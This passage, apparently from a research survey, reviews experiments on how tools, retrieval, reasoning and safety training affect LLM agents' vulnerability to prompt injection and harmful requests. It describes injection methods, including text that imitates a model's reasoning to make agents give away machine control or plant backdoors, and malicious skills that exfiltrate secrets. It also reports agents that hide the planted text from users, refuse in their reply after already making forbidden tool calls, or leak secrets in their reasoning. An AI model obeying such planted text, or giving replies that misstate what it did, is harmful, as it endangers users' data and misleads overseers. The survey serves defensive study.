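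The instruction was more effective at preventing any use of high-privilege tools. But it also told the model to retry a failed tool or try others at the same privilege level, which solves these tasks, so some of its benefit may come from that hint rather than from the general principle of least privilege.

An agent can also have a low rate of over-privileged use while leaving tasks unfinished. Without guidance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a high-privilege tool too early in 1.5% of tasks, but it completed only 19.9% of all tasks by any means. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which is safe but less useful than retrying. For Llama-3.1-8B, labels reduced early use of high-privilege tools from 12.9% to 3.9% but cut completion from 82.0% to 45.2%.

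### Read-only tools and harmful requests

A tool that can only read web pages has little privilege on any of these scales, but it can still change what the model does because the pages it fetches enter the model's context.

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, first appeared in 2024) found that models with safety training complied with harmful requests more readily through a browser than in a chat, according to *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026). This early comparison suggested that what the tools can do matters, but the models it tested are now old. Moving from a chat to a browser also changes several things at once, including the prompt, the text the model reads and the number of steps it takes.

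In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested four small open-weight models and GPT-4o-mini with no retrieval, with Wikipedia and with web search. Mistral 7B refused 86% of one set of harmful web tasks without retrieval and 57% with Wikipedia. On the same set, GPT-4o-mini refused 75% without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia, and 57% or 63% with web search, depending on the harness. Instructing the models to consider safety usually restored some of the lost refusals, but seldom all.

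In tests with Llama 3.2, a single Wikipedia document caused most of the drop in refusals, and adding more documents or improving the search changed little. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues suggest that retrieval may lead a model to treat its task as summarising information, or that an agent's instructions to search and answer may compete with its safety training. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations because the agents differed from the plain models in both their prompts and their access to documents.

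In another comparison, agents with no tools refused 97% of a set of unsafe prompts. The rate was 88% with web search, 85% with added tools for code, files and email, and 79% in Operator, an OpenAI product. The 88% and 85% are within each other's margins of error, and Operator is a separate product that differs in more than its tools, so these results don't establish that refusals fall steadily as agents gain power.

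Nawal and colleagues controlled these differences more closely. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and tested eight open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Another model scored each response from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full compliance. The average score was 1.80 with no page, 2.47 when the researchers pasted a relevant page into the prompt, and 2.66 when the model fetched the same page with a tool. If a score of 3 or more counts as a successful attack, the success rate over all responses rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% with the tool.

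The increase depended on the page being relevant to the harmful request. The prompts that included a page also told the model to base its answer on it, which might have encouraged compliance by itself, but the same wording and tool with an irrelevant page gave an average score of 1.72, slightly below the score with no page. Relevant pages that warned against the harmful behaviour still raised the average to 2.25. The harmful details in the responses were often absent from these pages, which suggests that a page on the topic leads the model to use information it learned in training.

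Timing had a smaller effect. The average score fell from 2.66 to 2.44 when the model fetched the page for a harmless request and received the harmful request only afterwards. Nawal and colleagues argue that a model is less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has called a tool to act on it. If so, tool admission is important even for a tool that only reads.

The effect was much weaker in some commercial models. Pages that warned against the behaviour raised the average score by 0.45 points across the open-weight models, but by only 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet. For two Gemini models, the increases were 0.39 and 0.61. Read-only retrieval can thus weaken a model's refusals, but the size of the effect varies greatly between models.

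### What an attacker could gain

The retrieval experiments come closest to measuring exploitability. A user who asks for harmful material is a direct attacker, and giving small open-weight models a read-only tool made them more likely to provide it. However, the harm in these experiments was the text of the reply, and the web pages contained no planted instructions. The results therefore do not show whether retrieval makes an agent more likely to follow instructions in a stranger's email.

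The bank experiment and the tests of tool choice had no attacker, so they measure mistakes during ordinary work. An attacker could exploit any tool the harness makes available, including those the model doesn't usually choose. For example, a planted instruction might make an email assistant use its most powerful tool even if the model normally picks the narrowest.

A preference for broad tools could still help an attacker indirectly. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that answers a calendar question with a tool that can also read the user's emails and files. If that call also returned emails, it could bring private data and a stranger's message into the context, while the narrow calendar tool would have returned neither. A task that needed only one part of the lethal trifecta could then involve two. This is plausible, but none of these experiments measured how often it happens or whether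 an attacker could exploit it.

Attackers could also target the privilege labels. Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the privilege ratings with random numbers and found that the labels kept most of their effect on two small models. They warn that a model can therefore follow a wrong label, and that labels must come from a source the attacker cannot alter. A permission limit that the harness enforces does not depend on how the model responds to labels.

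To find out how a tool's power affects exploitability, researchers would need to test the same model in the same harness with the same planted instructions, and vary only what the tools can do. They would also have to score whole sequences of calls, since calls that are harmless individually can do damage together. Such a test could separate the extra damage a successful attack does through a more powerful tool from any change in how often the model follows the planted instructions. Parkinson and colleagues mention one benchmark, GrantBox, that measures the misuse of privileges under attack, but their own tests do not include an attacker.

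## Experiments that isolate the model: reasoning and safety training

Researchers study how the backbone model contributes to an agent's exploitability by changing the model, its reasoning mode or its safety training while keeping the rest of the agent fixed.

### Testing one model call at a time

Bazinska and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Lakera, use the term "threat snapshot" for each frozen model call in their b³ benchmark. A snapshot contains the full context the model would receive at that point, the attacker's goal, the place in the context where the attack goes, and a rule for scoring how close the output comes to the goal. In one example, a coding assistant has just loaded a file of project rules that an attacker altered to make the model add a malicious package to its code.

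The benchmark software scores each output from 0 to 1 and tries each attack five times, since a model can respond differently to identical input. The model's vulnerability score is an average over repetitions, attacks and snapshots:

*V*(*m*, *T*) = (1/|*T*|) Σ₍ᵢ,ₗ₎ (1/|*A*ᵢ|) Σₐ (1/*N*) Σₖ *s*ₖ(*a*, *i*, *l*)

Here *m* is the model and *T* is the set of snapshots, each combining an agent *i* with a defence level *l*. *A*ᵢ is the set of attacks on agent *i*, *N* is the number of repetitions, and *s*ₖ is the score of attack *a* on repetition *k*. An attack that scores 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 over five repetitions averages 0.5. A model scores 0 overall if no attack makes any progress and 1 if every attack fully succeeds every time.

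The benchmark has ten agents with three levels of defence each. The first level is a basic system prompt, the second is a more detailed one, and the third is the basic prompt plus a check in which the same model acts as a judge. To collect attacks, Bazinska and colleagues ran an online game in which 947 players tried to exploit the agents, each player facing one of seven models. The players produced 194,331 unique attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers then tried every successful attack on all seven models and kept the seven strongest for each pairing of agent and defence level, or 210 in total. Each agent faces its 21 attacks at every level, and each model produces 3,150 scored outputs. This selection made the test much harder, as the 210 attacks had an average score of 0.56, against 0.18 for the weaker attacks that the researchers released to the public.

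The test covered 34 models, all now about a year old or older. In models with optional reasoning, turning it on usually lowered the vulnerability score. The exceptions were two of the smallest models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano. Size by itself made no significant difference. Without reasoning, the larger models in a family did no better than the smaller ones, and with reasoning they did only modestly better, mostly in the step from tiny to small. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had the best score. More capable models tended to be more secure, but the two most capable, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only 8th and 14th for security.

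The benchmark measures resistance to a fixed set of attacks written against seven models, so it does not account for attackers who could adapt to a model's reasoning. Bazinska and colleagues found that the ranking changed little when they selected the attacks differently, although the quality of the attacks mattered more than any other choice they examined. Their confidence intervals cover only the randomness in a model's responses, not the choice of attacks or agents. The overall score combines direct and indirect attacks whose goals range from stealing data to producing forbidden content, but a model's rank depends on the type of task.

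A snapshot ends after one call, so a high score does not show that the attacker would have completed a theft that takes several steps. The benchmark also does not measure utility. Closed models generally did better than open ones, but filters may explain some of the difference, because commercial models may include them and Bazinska and colleagues ran the open-weight models without any. Filters are less of a problem for the finding on reasoning, since they presumably apply whether a model's reasoning is on or off.

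### Larger reasoning budgets

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied how much 12 open-weight models reasoned, from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They made a model give its final answer when it reached its token limit and prompted it to continue if it stopped early.

A larger reasoning budget helped QwQ-32B resist planted instructions. It ignored about 35% of them with the smallest budget and about 75% with the largest. Its success rate at protecting a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Wu and colleagues attribute these gains to their prompts, which explicitly told the models what to ignore or protect. More reasoning gives a model more opportunity to notice and apply such instructions, so the gains may not carry over to an agent whose developer has given it no warning. Larger budgets hardly changed how often models refused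 harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every budget.

Wu and colleagues then looked for failures in the reasoning, which became more common with larger budgets. The share of cases in which R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning stayed free of the planted instruction's effects fell from about 90% to below 20%. They acknowledge that this matters little for most prompt injections, because the attacker wants to change the final output. It matters more when the attacker wants a secret, because an attacker who can see the reasoning could read the secret there.

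It could also matter for an agent that calls tools while it reasons, since the harness may run a harmful call before the model reaches its final answer. To simulate this, Wu and colleagues told models that they could call tools while reasoning. With a budget of 100 tokens, Phi-4-reason resisted every attack, but with 8,000 it resisted only about 87%. They attribute this to each additional token giving the model another chance to go wrong, so the risk accumulates as it does when an attacker tries repeatedly.

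This argument assumes that the risk never falls close to zero, which may be false for a model that recognises the attack halfway through. The result at 100 tokens may also be perfect only because a model that has to stop so early has little room to call anything. The models had no real tools, nor any built-in ability to use them while reasoning. The experiment identifies a way longer reasoning could harm an agent, but it is weak evidence that this happens in practice.

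### When a reasoning agent decides to follow an injection

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, tested the effect of reasoning in agents that ran their tasks to the end. They replayed AgentDojo tasks up to the first model call whose context contained the planted instruction, then ran the rest of each task repeatedly, usually eight times without reasoning and four times with it. Runs from the same starting point share the same history, so any differences between them come from what the model generates afterwards.

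This allowed them to measure how much of the outcome is settled as soon as the injection enters the context. If *p*(*s*) is the chance that the agent obeys from starting point *s*, and *ȳ* is the overall rate of obedience, the settled share is

*V* = Var[*p*(*s*)] / *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)

*V* is 1 if the agent always obeys from some starting points and never from the others, and 0 if it is equally likely to obey from all of them. For Qwen3-8B, *V* was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it, so the starting point determined less of the outcome when the model reasoned. Jia and colleagues also cut the reasoning short at different points and had the model continue several times from each. On banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning determined about a third of the remaining variation, and the first 70% determined about three-fifths. The reasoning therefore influences the model's decision and does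 not merely explain a choice it has already made.

Reasoning helped some models resist the planted instructions and made others more likely to follow them. The table gives attack success rates in banking tasks, all measured from the same 117 starting points with the same planted text. An attack counted as successful if the agent took an action that included the attacker's details, such as a transfer to the attacker's account.

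| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 6% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 66% |

Reasoning had opposite effects even though the attack and the starting points were identical, so the difference must come from the models, either from their training or from how long they reason and what they write. This also limits what b³ can establish about reasoning. Bazinska and colleagues found that reasoning harmed only the smallest models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash is larger than Flash-Lite, one of the two models it harmed in their tests.

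Reasoning helped more against some attack wordings than others. On the same banking tasks, it lowered Qwen3-8B's attack success rate by 22 percentage points when the planted text posed as a message from the user, but by only 7 points with each of two other wordings. The model reasoned for about as long in all three cases, so reasoning length does not explain the difference. Jia and colleagues suggest that a message posing as the user gives the model two apparently legitimate requests to weigh against each other, whereas an obvious attempt to override the user leaves less to consider. They did not test this explanation directly.

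Changing the reasoning budget can change a single model's results, as it did for QwQ-32B. But the gains and losses that Wu and colleagues measured appear to conflict mainly because of what they counted as a failure. More reasoning improved final answers but created more opportunities for failure along the way. The conflict between the b³ and AgentDojo results looks more like a difference between models, although the two tests also used different attacks and scoring rules.

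The AgentDojo figures also warrant caution. Nemotron's 6% without reasoning may partly reflect a failure to act at all. All the starting points came from runs of Qwen3-8B, so the other models had to continue another model's work. The models are also small or dated by the standards of late 2026. Random variation can easily hide small effects. On travel tasks, reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's attack success rate by 4.6 points on average, but a comparison with one run per task would have shown an increase 14% of the time.

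Reasoning may also change how an agent behaves after an attack succeeds. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026), a small case study of hiring, planted instructions in an unqualified applicant's CV. The reasoning and non-reasoning versions of a Qwen3 model both obeyed, but the reasoning version argued for the applicant more persuasively.

### Planted text that imitates reasoning

Ye and colleagues had found that models obey planted text far more often when it resembles their own reasoning. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents with working tools in an isolated network. They asked two large open-weight models, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2, to summarise a business document containing planted text. The text was designed to make the agent either give an outsider control of its machine or insert a backdoor into a code repository. For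 each goal, they compared ordinary instructions with text that imitated each model's reasoning, both with and without the markers that set reasoning apart from other text.

Neither model ever carried out the attack when the planted text was written as ordinary instructions. When the text imitated MiniMax's reasoning and included the markers, MiniMax gave up control of the machine in 42% of runs and inserted the backdoor in 50%. Without the markers, the rates were 8% and 10%. GLM's highest rate was 16%. The imitation was also harder for users to notice, because MiniMax's final reply did not mention the planted text in about 70% of runs with its own style and markers, compared with at most 2% of runs with ordinary instructions.

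A test that used only the ordinary instructions would have given both models a perfect score. This is a serious problem for any benchmark with a narrow set of attacks, particularly since the most effective style differed between the two models. However, the experiment does not completely isolate style. Illendula and colleagues point out that an imitation of a model's reasoning may also contain a plan that suits the model, which could help the attack succeed. They also did not run the agents with reasoning switched off, so their results show that reasoning models can be vulnerable to this kind of text, but not that the reasoning mode causes the vulnerability.

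In a separate test of direct attacks, they tried to make three models reveal customer records, again with text that imitated reasoning. Between 9% and 12% of runs leaked data, depending on the model. In about a fifth of the runs that leaked data, it appeared only in the reasoning and not in the reply. Wu and colleagues described this risk for secrets, and a filter that checks only replies would miss these leaks.

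### Training a model to rank its instructions

Safety training is easier to isolate than reasoning because researchers can test the same model before and after it. One form teaches a model to rank its sources of instructions. Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed this instruction hierarchy in 2024, and OpenAI's version now runs from system to developer to user to tool output. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it as a procedure that starts with the set of all possible responses, *B*₀, and takes each source in order of rank. If *C*ᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of source *i*, then

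*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model thus follows a lower-priority source only when this doesn't conflict with a higher-priority one. If the system prompt forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model ignores the user's request.

Taken literally, this rule would not stop every injection. Suppose a user asks an email assistant for a summary, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger. The assistant could do both, so the instructions are compatible, and under the rule it would follow the email's too. To prevent this, a higher-priority source must also instruct the assistant to ignore instructions in emails, or the assistant must be trained to treat all tool output as untrusted.

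Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on this hierarchy with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model generates several responses, and the training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each exercise contains a simple rule from a high-ranking source, such as a word that the response must include, and a short program that checks whether the model followed it. A second model, which has no safety guardrails, writes a lower-ranking message designed to make the first model break the rule. It tests its drafts on the current version of the first model and revises them, so the attacks get harder to resist as training proceeds. The rules are easy to follow so that when the model fails, it is because it followed the wrong instruction, not because the task was hard.

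A model could score well on many such exercises by refusing anything suspicious, so some exercises penalise needless refusals, such as refusing to share a password that the system prompt says is not confidential. When Guo and colleagues left these exercises out, the trained model's average helpfulness score fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

The full training raised GPT-5-Mini's resistance from 44% to 100% on an internal OpenAI benchmark of injections against agents, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark. Both benchmarks use fixed attacks. For a harder test, Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the models and let them revise their attempts.

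| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The monitor was the same model, which checked each response for violations of the hierarchy. The training clearly made attacks harder, since attackers succeeded on fewer tasks despite making more attempts. But the tasks were of the same types as the training exercises, so the table does not show how easily someone could hijack a tool-using agent. When Guo and colleagues trained another model to attack a fixed copy of the trained one, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed gradually.

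The training had little effect on science and mathematics scores, but it made the model somewhat worse at ordinary conversation. The model's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and its score on a measure of user preference fell from 46% to 40%.

### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, train models on a stricter rule, which is not to follow any instruction that arrives as data. Each training example has a trusted request, some data and an unrelated instruction planted in the data. In one example, the user wants a recipe for a given dish, and the data contains the dish's name and a question about yoga. The preferred response gives the recipe, and the rejected one answers the yoga question.

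The training method, direct preference optimisation, minimises the loss

*L* = −log *σ*( *β* log [*π*(*y*₁|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*₁|*x*)] − *β* log [*π*(*y*₂|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*₂|*x*)] )

where *x* is the input with the planted instruction, *y*₁ is the preferred response and *y*₂ is the rejected one. *π* gives a response's probability under the model in training and *π*₀ its probability under the original model, *σ* is the logistic function, and *β* is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the original model.

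An earlier method, *SecAlign* (2024), usually planted the instruction at the end of the data. Chen and colleagues found that this taught the model a shortcut: it ignored the last instruction in any message and returned an empty response. In an agent, that last instruction is often the user's request. They corrected this by planting about half of the instructions at the beginning. The table shows the effect on Llama 3.3 70B in three benchmarks, including InjecAgent, which tests agents with tools, and WASP, which tests agents that browse the web.

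| Measure | Before training | Trained with instructions at the end | Trained with instructions at either end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo utility, no attack | 59.8% | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo attack success rate | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent attack success rate | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| WASP utility | 62.2% | 48.6% | 59.5% |
| WASP attack success rate, whole attack | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |

The agent in the middle column has the lowest attack success rates, but it could do less than a sixth of its legitimate AgentDojo tasks. The last column is better evidence that training can make a useful agent more resistant, since the model kept nearly all of its utility on WASP and gained some on AgentDojo. Chen and colleagues also report that their method gives better overall security than SecAlign, including against attacks optimised for the particular model. They describe it as an initial step,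 not a solution to prompt injection.

The method depends on the harness labelling untrusted text correctly. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot change these labels or make text escape its assigned role. If a harness put an untrusted document into the user's message, the model would have no basis for ignoring the document's instructions.

### Refusing harmful requests

The planted instructions in this training were harmless, so the model learned to ignore them because of their source, not their content. This does not teach the model to refuse a user's harmful requests, which is a separate skill. Chen and colleagues exclude malicious users from their tests, and *SecAlign* acknowledges that its method does not defend against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals.

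The two skills overlap when the developer writes refusal rules into the system prompt, because a harmful request then conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction. With such rules in place, the training by Guo and colleagues reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%. Anthropic found a similar benefit when it tested Claude Opus 5. The model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions that Anthropic's chat service adds than without a system prompt.

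A direct attacker can also disguise the purpose of a request. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones, with 53 simulated tools. The harmful tasks varied in how well they concealed their purpose and how many steps they required. Better concealment lowered refusal rates in nearly every model and at nearly every task length.

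Concealment may succeed even though the model can recognise the harm. When Ma and colleagues asked the models beforehand whether the harmful tasks could cause harm, the models put the probability above 99%. They could apparently identify the danger when asked, but often failed to act on it during the task.

The number of steps had no consistent effect. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, refused more of the longest tasks than of the shortest. Ma and colleagues suggest that long tasks exceed some agents' abilities and that the resulting failures look like refusals. If so, the refusal rates partly measure ability, and a more capable version of the same agent might complete harmful tasks that the tested version appeared to refuse.

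Ma and colleagues found their largest contrast between the reasoning and standard versions of Qwen3-235B, which refused 27% and 74% of harmful tasks, respectively. When the researchers told the models which tool to use at each step, the gap narrowed, with refusal rates of 70% and 94%. But the two versions were trained separately, so this is not a comparison of one model with reasoning switched on and off. Ma and colleagues suspect that training for complex planning weakened the reasoning version's refusals. The budget experiments fit this explanation, because giving the same model more room to reason barely changed how often it refused.

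### Whether aligned models are easier to mislead

A model that follows instructions more faithfully might also be more likely to follow an attacker's instructions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) claim to have found this "Alignment-Security Paradox" in *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*. They tested coding agents with malicious skills that contained no code. The skills presented harmful actions as routine compliance requirements, and the agent had to write the harmful code itself. The table gives averages over three harnesses.

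| Model | Sent all the targeted secrets | Sent only harmless or incomplete data | Ran the attacker's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62.1% | 19.9% | 30.6% |
| GLM-5 | 52.4% | 24.3% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 36.0% | 48.6% | 64.4% |

Liu and colleagues base their claim on the first column of results. They regard GPT-5.4 mini as the most strongly aligned of the three models and argue that its skill at carrying out complex rules made it more vulnerable. But they did not measure alignment, and the models come from different developers and differ in many other ways. The last column suggests the opposite, because MiniMax-M2.7 ran the attacker's code about twice as often as GPT-5.4 mini.

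Even the results on theft do not show that MiniMax resisted better. The agent sent the attacker something in 82% of cases with GPT-5.4 mini, 77% with GLM-5 and 85% with MiniMax (the sum of the first two columns). MiniMax obeyed about as often as the others but sent the wrong data more often. Liu and colleagues attribute some of these partial leaks to the model misunderstanding the skill's instructions. They also credit safety training with some outright refusals to run the attacker's code, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that alignment increases vulnerability.

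A narrower version of the claim remains plausible. The harness loads a skill's text into the context as guidance for the agent, often in the system prompt. Training a model to rank its sources would not help it resist an attacker's text placed in a high-ranking role, and might make it more likely to obey that text. Researchers could test this by comparing one model before and after such training, with the same malicious skill placed first in a trusted role and then in an untrusted one.

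### Injection results in system cards

Developers test their models against injection and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat reported figures from the card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, injection attacks failed in all 200 attempts, even without added safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with reasoning on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

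The comparison between coding and screen use does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the environment also changed. The figures for repeated attempts are more informative. If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The actual rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts, so the attempts were not independent, and some attacks or situations must have been much harder than others. The safeguards helped, but a persistent attacker still succeeded more than half the time.

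Later Claude models have improved on some tests but not on others. Anthropic stated in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but on tests of coding and computer use, it scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Refusals can also vary with the setting. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often as they did.

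## Experiments on the model's decision to call a tool

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal and colleagues tested tool admission, the model's decision to call a tool, in seven open-weight models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. The models' only tool fetched web pages. In each of 296 harmful requests, the user gave the address of a real page on the request's topic and told the model to use that page for a harmful task. In a matching harmless request, the user asked for a summary of the same page.

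The models called the tool for 95–100% of the harmless requests and for 8–90% of the harmful ones. The address was the same in both, so the difference must come from what the user wanted done.

### Harm with and without a call

A model that doesn't call the tool may still give a harmful answer from what it learned in training. Nawal and colleagues therefore score the reply in both cases, using a protocol they call ADMIT, and split the total like this:

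*P*(harm) = *P*(call) × *P*(harm | call) + *P*(no call and harm)

Llama-3.1-8B called the tool for 70.3% of harmful requests, and 60.1% of its replies after a call were harmful. It gave no harmful replies without a call, so it replied harmfully to 42.2% of all the requests (0.703 × 0.601). Mistral-7B called the tool for only 23 of the 296 requests (7.8%), and all 23 replies were harmful. But it also gave harmful replies to 176 of the 273 requests where it made no call, so it replied harmfully to 199 requests in total (67.2%).

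A test that counted only harm that followed a tool call would rank Mistral-7B as the safest of the seven models, although only two of the others did more harm in total. Mistral is an extreme case, accounting for 8.5 of the 11.2 percentage points that harm without a call adds to the models' average total.

The totals also depend on what counts as harmful. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. With a threshold of 4, which requires explicitly prohibited content, the average harm rate after a call falls from 74.5% to 59.5%. Llama-3.1-8B's rate falls from 60.1% to 24.0%, which would cut its total to about 17%. The call itself never counts as harmful because the tool can only read, but a call to a tool that sends money could do harm whatever the model wrote afterwards.

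Supplying the address might have made the models unusually willing to use the tool. When Nawal and colleagues left it out, six of the seven models still called the tool with a made-up address for 16–58% of the harmful requests. The seventh, Mistral-7B, did so for 0.7%.

They also tried two defences that change only the text the model receives: a safety warning in the system prompt and a tool description that discourages unsafe calls. In the six models with complete results, using both lowered the average call rate for harmful requests from 57.4% to 43.2%. The rate fell by 35.8 percentage points in Hermes-3-8B but rose by 2.4 in Qwen2.5-7B, so developers can't assume these defences will work on a model they haven't tested.

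The language of a harmful request also affects whether a model calls a tool. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested ten models, including larger and commercial ones. Translating the harmful requests from English into six other languages raised the average call rate from 46.9% to 67.4%. In four commercial models, the call rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, while the rate for harmless requests stayed near 95% in both languages, so a general tendency to call tools does not explain the increase. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of harmful requests that led to both a call and a harmful reply rose from about 9% in English to about 62% in Igbo.

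After a tool call, the smallest models gave less harmful replies in other languages, but often because they failed to understand the request or write a usable answer. In an audit of non-harmful replies from four small models in Chinese or Hindi, only 40.0% were genuine refusals. Another 51.5% cited language difficulties or failed to do the task.

### Topic, operation and specificity

To find out what makes a model withhold a tool call, Nawal and colleagues took 147 harmful requests that could be split into a topic, an operation and a specific detail. In a request to explain step by step how to produce a controlled substance, the topic is the substance, the operation is explaining how to produce it, and the specific detail is "step by step". They had GPT-4o replace the topic or the operation with neutral wording, or delete the specific detail, in every combination. This 2 × 2 × 2 design gives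 eight versions of each request, all with the same page address. The table shows how often the models called the tool.

| Harmful parts kept | Average of seven models | Granite-3.1-8B | Mistral-Nemo-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Topic | 84.8% | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| Specificity | 83.3% | 95.9% | 99.3% |
| Topic and specificity | 81.6% | 95.9% | 100.0% |
| Operation | 74.0% | 75.5% | 98.0% |
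| Operation and specificity | 70.6% | 72.8% | 98.6% |
| Topic and operation | 66.3% | 70.1% | 96.6% |
| All three | 48.8% | 27.2% | 95.9% |

The effect of a part is the average rise in the call rate when it is absent. For the operation, with *r* as the call rate,

effect = ¼ Σ [*r*(without operation) − *r*(with operation)],

where the sum runs over the four combinations of topic and specificity. In the average column, the four differences are 12.3, 18.5, 12.7 and 32.8 points, so the effect is 19 points. The same calculation gives 8 points for the topic and 7 for specificity.

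These averages don't show how strongly the effect of each part depends on the others. Adding the harmful topic to an otherwise neutral request lowers the call rate by only 1.5 points, but adding it to a request that already has the other two parts lowers it by 21.8. The models became less likely to call the tool mainly when all three parts were present.

The effects differed greatly between models. The effect of the operation was 40.1 points in Llama-3.2-3B but only 2.6 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, which called the tool in nearly every case. In Mistral-7B it was −6.1 points, so this model called the tool more often when the operation was harmful. The topic effect ranged from about 1 to 13 points and the specificity effect from about 0 to 14. In three commercial models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the operation again had the largest effect, at 22.8 to 51.0 points.

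When the user asked for something protective or educational on the same harmful topic, six of the seven models called the tool at least 99.7% of the time, so the models were probably not reacting to the topic alone. This behaviour is sensible because a doctor, for example, may need a model to open pages about drugs.

The 19 points cannot be attributed to harmfulness alone, because replacing the operation also changes the wording and often makes the request vaguer or less natural. The split into parts was also imperfect. Another AI model accepted all three parts in only 86 of the 134 requests it judged, though the effects in those 86 were almost the same.

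### Refusing in words while making the call

A model can refuse a request in writing and call a tool for it in the same turn. In tests by Nawal and colleagues, 33.6% of the tool calls made for harmful requests came with a written refusal. The share ranged from zero in Mistral-7B to 46.6% in Mistral-Nemo-12B. The models wrote these refusals before they had seen the page, so its contents cannot have prompted them.

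*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) had already found this contradiction in six leading models of early 2026. Cartagena and Teixeira built simulated agents for six regulated fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and asked the agents for data they were not supposed to access, often using a known jailbreak. A run counts as a "GAP" case if the agent makes a forbidden tool call but its final reply refuses the request and reveals no personal data.

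When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs but had made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). The rate was 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 34% and 53% for the other four models. A system prompt that told the models to check whether each action was authorised raised the share of GPT-5.2's runs without a forbidden call to 73%, from 31% with a neutral prompt. Even with that prompt, 219 GAP cases remained, with some in every model.

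Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final reply, which comes after all the calls. Some GAP cases may therefore be runs in which the model fetched the data, identified it as something it should not disclose, and left it out of the reply. Such a run is still a failure if the query itself breaks a rule, but the user does not get the data. With a tool that deletes records, a refusal in the final reply would come too late to prevent the deletion.

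The differences between models are also hard to interpret. With the neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21–33% for the other models, but it called no tool in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that much of Claude's advantage came from avoiding tools rather than from better judgement about them. But calling no tool is often the right response to a harmful request, and the comparison of runs with at least one call excludes those successes.

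### The same request in a chat and with tools

The bank experiment by Yu, Carroll and Bentley compared what models wrote without a tool to what they did with one. Two later studies made similar comparisons with more models and more closely matched requests.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models harmful requests, first in a chat and then with tools, and counted the tool calls that broke one of 20 fixed rules. Of the requests a model had refused in the chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe call when it had tools. Qwen had the higher rate even though it refused more requests in the chat (75%, against 67% for Command R), so refusals in a chat were a poor guide to behaviour with tools. Command R's low rate needs a caveat, because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was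 unsafe.

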